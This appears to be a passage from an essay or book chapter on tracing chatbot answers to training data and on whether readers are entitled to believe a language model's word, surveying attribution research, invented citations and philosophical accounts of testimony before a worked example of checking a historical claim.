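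Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the missing test on models small enough to retrain. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

By the published figures, the model trained on everything correctly answered about 660 of 3,221 multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings. The other model, trained after the researchers had removed every supporting sentence they could identify, failed on only 261 of those and got the remaining 400 or so right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and removing names also made the model less likely to choose some wrong options. Still, a model can evidently give a correct answer without having read a sentence that states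 it.

For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the team checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. On average, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Not all of these are mistakes, since a sentence about Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. But some fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", also scored highly, which the researchers attribute to a step in the calculation that favours short texts. The method did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top results contained the relevant construction.

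### Influence and support at scale

Chang and colleagues searched the entire 160-billion-token training corpus of a model with 8 billion weights for the texts behind 5,415 facts. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored the results, which took up 87 terabytes. They could then look up any number of answers without recomputing those gradients.

The researchers compared their method, TrackStar, with two ordinary search methods that don't use the model. One ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer, and the other by similarity of meaning. To measure support, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

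| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search by shared words | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that support an answer, but much worse at finding texts that make the model more likely to give it. A smaller test on Wikipedia sentences confirmed that support and influence differ. Sentences already labelled as stating a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points.

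The measure of influence starts from a finished model, so it can underrate the texts that taught the model a fact. If the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, another sentence saying so will barely change it. This may partly explain some odd results, such as a page about an Amsterdam orchestra ranking first among the texts behind the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is German. Other results look like noise, such as an advertisement for a comedy podcast ranking first for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

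Chang and colleagues also found that as models grew and trained for longer, influential texts were more likely to state the fact. The gap may therefore be narrower in today's largest models, but nobody has traced the assertions of one of these models through its whole training corpus. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a method that needs up to 20 times less storage than an earlier one to a model with 70 billion weights. However, they searched only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, whereas a pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents. *STRIDE* (2026) covers pretraining, for models with up to 1.38 billion weights and up to 18 billion training tokens, and is more than ten times as fast as the best earlier method. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no method was best at every task, so the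 choice of method still depends on the purpose.

### Matching exact words

A much faster approach is to search the training corpus for the model's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

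The search is fast because the software lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there, as a dictionary lists words. It can then find the longest match for any part of an answer by looking in one place in the list. It keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. The index needs 40 terabytes of fast storage but no specialized AI chips.

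When an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool highlighted the phrase and showed training documents that contained it, with links to the original web pages. A user can read the phrase in context and judge whether the site is reliable. Not every document is so useful. An AI judge rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, giving the first document an average of 1.82 and the first five an average of 1.50.

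Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. This is easy to forget because a highlighted passage looks like a footnoted quotation. If a model gave 23 April 1564 as Shakespeare's date of birth, the tool would probably find more than ten pages with those words and show a random ten. All ten could be genuine training texts and still contain no evidence about the birth.

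The tool also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short passages but was ineffective on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which must explain part of the difference, but they are also what a user would most want to trace.

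### Teaching a model to name its sources

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that training loses information about where data came from unless developers take steps to keep it. One way is to label each document and train the model to produce the label along with the fact.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each label combined letters from the surnames in the document. Putting the label once at the beginning or end worked poorly, apparently because the model connected it with the whole document rather than with the separate facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked better. When a model with 1.1 billion weights answered correctly, its first choice of label was right 47% of the time. But the repeated labels added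 about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A version that needed less training text put the label only at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the label.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved on to real documents and used their titles as labels. They also generated questions and answers about each document, some going from the title to facts and others from facts to the title. Training the model in both directions addresses the problem behind the reversal curse. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct. The middle columns are for a model with 7 billion weights.

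| Material | Title added to text | Title and generated questions | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

The extra training greatly improved the citations, but at least two-thirds were still wrong. It also required seven times as much generated text as the original documents contained. The software let the small model choose only titles in the collection, so all of its wrong citations were to real documents, and a reader could not have caught them by checking that the documents existed.

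GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations were right. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 to the list of titles. It did better on Wikipedia, probably because article titles are usually the names of people, places and things. A model that answers a question about Dante can guess that Wikipedia has an article called "Dante" without having learned anything from it.

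Even a correct label does not show what caused an answer. The 7-billion-weight model had very likely been trained on Wikipedia before Huang and colleagues trained it further, and the same facts appear on many other sites. Their training taught it which document contains a fact, which helps a reader find support. The invented documents are a better test of memory because the model could not have been trained on them anywhere else. In a separate experiment with only those documents, a model named the correct title 95% of the time when given the full text, but 54% of the time when given a question and its own answer.

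More recent systems trace output at other levels. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to tag each answer with the training dataset it draws on. This would help a developer find a faulty dataset but would not point a reader to a specific text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights, designed so that users can trace any part of its output to training data, the prompt and concepts that people can understand.

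### Invented references and retrieved ones

Most models have had no such training, but they still produce references when users ask for them. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots invented 86% to 91% of the references they gave from memory and wrongly attributed 24% to 46% of the real ones. The models tested are now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current rates.

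Models invent references for the same reason they invent birthdays, since references have a regular form but the details of any one may be rare or missing in the corpus. Archival references are especially easy to imitate. A model that has read many shelf marks and folio numbers can produce a convincing one for a letter that nobody wrote. If a user then requests the letter, the archive's staff may have to search for it. Even when they find nothing, they may be unable to rule out that the letter exists, because many archives have uncatalogued volumes.

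A model with a search tool can cite pages it has just retrieved, which should greatly reduce invented references. Huang and colleagues found that retrieved citations were better than citations from memory when the search system was good, but worse when it was poor. Combining the two generally worked best. Retrieval also made the input for each question about 130 times as long.

Even a retrieved page may not support the sentence that cites it. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the model may also have answered from its weights and added the page afterwards. The page itself may be a bad source, like the neo-Nazi edition of *Der Giftpilz* that ChatGPT referred Waddington to. To check a citation properly, a reader has to confirm that the document exists, that it contains what the model attributes to it, and that its author was in a position to know.

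The user can also ask the model where it learned something, but has little reason to trust the reply, because the model predicts a plausible source just as it predicts a plausible date. If thousands of texts each contributed slightly to an answer, no short reply would be accurate. The reply may still help the user decide where to look, particularly for well-known facts whose sources many texts discuss.

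### Why outsiders usually cannot check

Exact matching requires the training corpus, and influence functions require the model's weights as well. Companies with commercial models usually keep both secret. Even talkie's developers, who released their model, have not released its corpus.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training", as Huang and colleagues note. A summary can show what kinds of material a developer used and where much of it came from, which could help a historian judge whether a model is likely to have been trained on any digitized parish registers. But it does not let the historian search the texts, and it cannot show whether a particular page got through the filters, how many copies of a claim remained after duplicates were removed, or which texts influenced a given answer.

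Tracing is technically possible even when the training data is secret. Liu and colleagues point out that any company with access to its own training data could offer a tool like theirs, so users could see matching passages without downloading the corpus. The company might not want to, because such a tool also makes copyrighted, private or offensive material easier to find. Incorrect traces can also cause harm, and Sindlinger and colleagues mention the risk of paying the wrong authors or blaming the wrong texts.

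### When the source is itself doubtful

Even a perfect trace ends at a training document, which may be no better founded than the model's answer, like the 1773 footnote that gave Shakespeare's birthday. Machine-written text adds many more such documents. Suppose a chatbot invents a date, someone publishes it on a website, and the page enters the next model's corpus. Exact matching will then find a training document that states the date, but the document's only source is the chatbot's guess.

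Repeated training on such text also tends to eliminate rare facts. Imagine that a model reproduces the statistics of its corpus perfectly, that its output becomes the whole corpus for the next model, and that this happens again and again. Each corpus contains n statements. A fact that appears k times in one corpus will be missing from the next with probability

(1 − k/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵏ.

For a fact that appears once, this is about 37%. If it survives, it may appear once, twice or more often, and the process repeats. Let qₜ be the probability that a fact with one mention has disappeared after t rounds. Then q₀ = 0 and

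qₜ₊₁ = e^(qₜ − 1).

A fact with k mentions disappears only if all k lines of copies die out, which has a probability of about qₜᵏ.

| Mentions at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 50 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.02% |

Famous facts survive for a long time, but the prisoner with one line in a logbook soon disappears, and nothing in the process can bring him back. Real models would probably lose rare facts faster, since they learn those facts badly to begin with and a low temperature favours common answers.

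The calculation assumes that nobody keeps the original texts. If developers add them to every new corpus, the facts in them can never vanish, although the texts' share of the corpus will fall as machine-written text accumulates. Machine-written text can also help a model learn, as the generated questions used by Huang and colleagues did. Those questions restated documents given to the model that generated them, so a reader could look up the human source of each one.

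People can also publish text to change what models say. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with generated documents, described earlier, suggest that this could work. However, the researchers trained the model directly on their documents, which is easier than getting them through the filters of a web corpus. If a model has a search tool, a false page can also reach its answer as soon as the tool retrieves it.

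Counting sources doesn't help against planted text, because whoever plants a claim can publish it any number of times. Corney's method is more useful. A reader can look for the earliest text that makes the claim and ask how its author could have known. If all the texts appeared within a few weeks of each other and none refers to an older record, even a thousand of them may be no better evidence than one.

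## What a reader is entitled to believe on a model's word

Most people who ask a chatbot a question read the answer and either believe it or don't, without ever tracing it to its original source. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for gaining a belief by taking another's word for it.

A reader may be able to learn something from a source that doesn't know it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately. The pupils can come to know that humans evolved from earlier species, although the teacher doesn't believe it. Some philosophers disagree because they think testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. But people learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs. Whether a reader may believe what a model says is therefore a separate question from whether the model knows it.

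### Two views of testimony

Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, think that trust needs independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives their position as follows. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer

1. has positive reasons for thinking that the testimony is reliable, and these reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony;
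2. has no undefeated defeater, meaning a reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true that other evidence does not cancel.

A programmer who has run hundreds of a model's programs and seen them work has evidence of its reliability that doesn't depend on testimony. Few people can test a model's answers about medieval history in the same way. They can look the answers up in books, but books are testimony too, and so is a published test score. Critics of reductionism raise the same objection to requiring such evidence before trusting people, since hardly anyone has time to check most of what others have told them. It is reasonable to require evidence of reliability, but probably too strict to exclude testimony from that evidence.

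DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, describes a version by the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker that is easier to apply. The hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said something. A friend who reports a flying saucer may be joking, mistaken or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent. Sincerity may not apply to a model, but a reader can still consider what best explains its answer. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the best explanation is that many people in a position to know have written this. If it gives an exact birthday for a prisoner in Havana, the best explanation may be that biographies usually contain one.

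Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, an early defender of this view, argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe one another and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. Next-token prediction gives a model no comparable disposition to tell the truth, although post-training may partly substitute for one. Readers' sense of whom to distrust also works badly with models, because an invented date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

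Critics say that a default right to believe what they are told makes people gullible. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Lackey, you see aliens drop a notebook and read in it, in what appears to be English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the report, but believing it seems irrational.

Readers know much more about chatbots than about aliens, and some of what they know is reason to doubt the answers. Anyone who has learned that models invent birthdays for obscure people already has a defeater for any such birthday a model gives. For subjects with few records, the two views therefore lead to much the same advice, which is to withhold belief until there is evidence that the model is reliable on that subject.

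DuVall concludes that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier. The thesis's introduction, however, allows ordinary trust if the reader does a lot of work first. Although experts usually have to meet a higher standard than ordinary testifiers such as neighbours, DuVall's conclusion makes more sense if people judge experts by their record in one field but trust a neighbour partly as a person.

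### Whether a model asserts anything

Testimony normally involves an assertion, in which a speaker presents something as true and takes responsibility for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that language models do not make assertions. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to penalize it. On their account, base models fail the first requirement, and models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but fail the second.

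Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can remember how often a chatbot was wrong, and human ratings during post-training make it responsive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare chatbots to a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints and so responds to criticism, but still doesn't assert anything.

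Williams and Bayne also give the case for chatbot assertion. A fine-tuned chatbot's outputs have the function of informing people. The chatbot can switch from stating facts to asking questions or writing fiction, and when a user challenges a statement, it can defend, explain or withdraw it. They propose a middle category, proto-assertion, which they illustrate with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She may not understand the norms of assertion or care about her credibility, but she comes close to telling you where she went.

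That seems a fair description of a chatbot's behaviour, but it gives a reader little reason to believe a particular answer. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* explains that such an answer lacks the backing of a person who stakes some of their reputation on what they assert in public. Identical texts can therefore deserve different reactions depending on how they were produced.

A company could stand behind its chatbot's answers, as a police department might stand behind fines that an AI system issues for it. Williams and Bayne point out that no person or organization has agreed to endorse whatever an ordinary chatbot generates. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also questions attempts to hold the chatbot's owner responsible instead, on the grounds that speakers in a conversation owe their commitments to one another. A company that sells a chatbot loses customers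 if the chatbot is often wrong, but it loses almost nothing from one wrong answer about a village in colonial Paraguay, because hardly anyone would notice.

### Indifference to truth, and make-believe

A harsher criticism is that chatbots produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike liars, who keep track of the truth to hide it, bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true. Critics apply the term to chatbots because training rewards text that looks right. They need not assume that a chatbot intends to mislead anyone.

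Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, mostly agrees. He argues that what a model represents depends on norms for its proper use, as a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a confused tourist follows it in Brussels. Developers train language models on texts rather than on measurements of the world, so in his view a model represents a class of appropriate texts. Someone who reads its output as a direct report about the world is misusing it, like the tourist. But Ruyant also holds that developers help set these norms. Developers now test their models for factual accuracy and rank correct answers above wrong ones, so by his standard truth may be becoming part of what makes a text appropriate.

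The charge of indifference to truth therefore fits base models better than finished assistants. A reader may still be able to learn from either, because even an indifferent model's answer can track a fact through its training texts. Indifference is a reason to consider a model's track record rather than rely on its good faith.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbot output is literally meaningless and that users engage in make-believe when they treat it as speech. They need not be deluded, and they can still learn from it. Someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where a real town is. Similarly, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" gains real information through what Mallory calls quasi-testimony. Ruyant also concludes that conversations with chatbots are fictions,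 in which users imagine how an appropriate conversation would go.

Williams and Bayne object that the make-believe account brings a chatbot no closer to being a speaker than a calculator is. Picturing Italy as a boot is informative because its coast really has that shape, but a reader can't tell from the make-believe which of a chatbot's answers are safe to use outside it. Mallory says that different systems deserve different levels of trust and leaves a full theory to others. Whether the conversation is proto-assertion, bullshit or make-believe, a reader still needs evidence of how well the answers match the facts.

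### The model as an instrument

One alternative is to treat a model as an instrument with a known error rate. The reader then does not have to decide whether the model makes assertions, and its lack of responsibility matters no more than a thermometer's. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) gives an account that fits this approach, in which models can reliably pass on information that other people have justified but have no reasons of their own for it. A reader who relies on such a model may well form a true belief without understanding why it is true. Hila worries that if whole professions work this way, fewer people will be able to judge the reasons for what everyone believes.

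To use the instrument properly, a reader must know how often this version of the model is right about this kind of question, when people ask it in a similar way. Its stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated for such questions. Several discoveries would defeat the belief, for example that

- the developer has replaced the model since the test;
- the prompt suggested the answer;
- the model gives a different answer when the reader asks again;
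- the test covered a different kind of question.

The last of these is easy to miss. Suppose that a model answers 95% of a test's questions correctly, and a reader asks it when a village in colonial Paraguay got its first school. It is tempting to conclude that the answer has a 95% chance of being right. But suppose that 96% of the test questions concern well-recorded subjects, on which the model is right 98% of the time, and that it is right only 23% of the time on the rest. Its average is

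0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.23 = 0.95.

If the school is like the second group, the answer has a 23% chance of being right. The average does not guarantee even 23%, because a model could get every question in the second group wrong and still score as high as 96%. These numbers are invented, but Claude Opus 5 showed a similar gap between questions about African politics and those about African official statistics.

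A separate score for thinly recorded subjects would be more useful, if the test had enough questions about them. If only 40 of a test's 1,000 questions covered such subjects, a score of 23% on them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Test writers also need to know the right answers, so they choose questions that existing records can answer. Nobody can measure a model's error rate on events that left no evidence.

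### The model as an index

A reader can treat a model as an index to human testimony. An entry in a book's index shows where to look, but it isn't evidence for the book's claims. Similarly, the model suggests a document, a name or a search term, and the reader then decides whether to believe the person who wrote the document. The model's reliability matters much less in this case, because a false lead usually wastes only time.

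A reader must check a document that a model cites like any other citation, including how its author could have known the claim was true. If the author only repeated a rumour, or if another chatbot wrote the page, the reader is not entitled to believe the claim. Accurate references can also give a false impression of the subject as a whole. If a model lists six works on commercial forestry and none on Indigenous forestry, a reader can verify all six and still not notice what is missing.

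Ruyant allows that people can use a model to learn about language and, through that, about the world. If a model always gives Shakespeare's birthday as 23 April, a reader may reasonably infer, without consulting a document, that many people have written this date. To conclude that Shakespeare was born on that date, the reader also needs a reason to think that those people knew when he was born.

### What historians ask of a source

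Historians decide how far to trust a document by working out who wrote it, when, for whom and from what evidence. This method, called source criticism, gives very different results for the baptism entry in the Stratford register and for an answer that a model generates from its weights.

| Question | Entry for Shakespeare's baptism | A model's answer from its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | A parish clerk, and later a copyist | No single author; many writers, developers and raters influenced it |
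| When? | 1564, copied around 1600 | The sentence is new, but its information may come from any year before the cutoff |
| For whom? | The parish | The user, drawing on texts written for other readers |
| From what evidence? | A ceremony in the parish church | Usually impossible to tell |

A historian can use even a biased document if its origin and purpose are known. A Havana customs ledger that lists enslaved people among other imports is good evidence of what officials counted and poor evidence of how those people lived. The historian can allow for the clerk's purpose because the ledger is plainly a customs record. A model may combine that ledger with memoirs, later histories and quiz pages in a single paragraph, and a reader cannot allow for a source's purpose without knowing that the source influenced the answer.

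Neither the model's account of its sources nor a published description of the corpus can fill these gaps for an individual sentence. Retrieval helps more, because a reader can ask all four questions about a page the model fetched.

For historical models, Yakura and colleagues recommend that researchers report the corpus, its size and boundary date, what the model does and does not represent, and how the views in its output compare with evidence from the period. Their experiment illustrates why readers need this information.

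### Talking with the past

In the experiment described earlier, participants were randomly assigned to talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted how that model would judge four moral questions, such as whether spanking a child is justifiable. They also rated the values of people about 100 years ago and of people today on the same seven-point scale. Yakura and colleagues subtracted the rating for the past from the rating for today, so a negative score means a participant thinks morals have declined.

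| | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Average score after | +0.07 | −0.54 |
| Share who thought people valued morality less today, before | 61.2% | 53.8% |
| Share who thought so after | 40.5% | 50.4% |

On average, the talkie group stopped believing in a decline. Their ratings of people today hardly changed, so the difference came from lower ratings of people in the past. Because assignment was random, using talkie must have caused most of the difference between the groups. But the groups' models also differed in size and style, and only the talkie group knew it was talking to a model from the past. The researchers measured the effect within minutes and do not know whether it lasted.

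It is less clear that the participants were entitled to their new belief. They had discussed subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage, but the rating was about kindness and honesty. The researchers had also chosen contested subjects, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. In the talkie group, ratings of people 20 years ago fell too, from 5.62 to 5.24, although talkie had not been trained on any text about that period. They also fell slightly in the other group. Participants who predicted talkie's answers well changed their minds no more than those who predicted them badly.

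The researchers rightly checked talkie's verdicts against old opinion polls. They had polls for eight of the twelve questions, first conducted between 1936 and 1969, and talkie's verdict matched the majority on five. Guessing by coin toss would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls are also later than talkie's texts, so the result is weak evidence either way. It doesn't support using talkie to measure public opinion in 1930.

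The participants' belief may still be closer to the truth than before, because other research cited by Yakura and colleagues suggests that people generally overestimate how moral earlier generations were. But if it is closer, the participants were partly lucky, since they had no good evidence that talkie's opinions represented the public's.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a chatbot tells a reader that most Americans in 1930 disapproved of married women taking paid jobs. The claim is plausible, and talkie's books and newspapers may contain plenty of support for it. To find out whether to believe it, the reader could do the following:

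1. **Ask again in new sessions, with different wording.** If the answers conflict, the reader should not rely on any of them. If they agree, the claim may still be a common mistake.
2. **Decide what evidence could support it.** Editorials and novels are not enough for a claim about most Americans, so the reader should look for a poll.
3. **Find the original poll.** The model might point to a Gallup question from 1936. The reader should find Gallup's published result, since a web page that repeats the claim might have taken it from another page.
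4. **Read the exact question.** According to Yakura and colleagues, Gallup asked whether people approved of a wife working for pay in business or industry when her husband could support her. The question does not cover wives whose husbands were out of work, and it may not cover farm work or domestic service.
5. **Check the date.** The poll came six years after 1930, during the Depression, when many people may have felt that a working wife was taking a job from a man with a family. The reader needs other evidence that opinion in 1930 was similar.
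6. **Find out whom the interviewers questioned.** If they mainly looked for likely voters, for example, the sample would have left out many poor and Black Americans.
7. **Look for evidence that does not depend on this poll.** A second survey with its own sample would help. Ten articles quoting the first one would not.

If the published result shows a clear majority against, and the sample was reasonable, the reader can believe the narrower claim that most Americans in 1936 disapproved of a wife earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her. The evidence for this is Gallup's interviews, so it no longer matters how the chatbot arrived at its answer. The original claim about 1930 remains a reasonable guess.

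The same checks could give a different result for a similar question. If the reader asks what Black domestic servants in rural Georgia thought about married women's work in 1930, the chatbot may answer just as fluently. But the Gallup poll may have included few of these women or none, and its question was about business and industry. Letters, interviews or church records might reveal what some of them thought. Without such evidence, the reader has no good reason to believe the chatbot's answer, even if the chatbot answers other questions about the period well.
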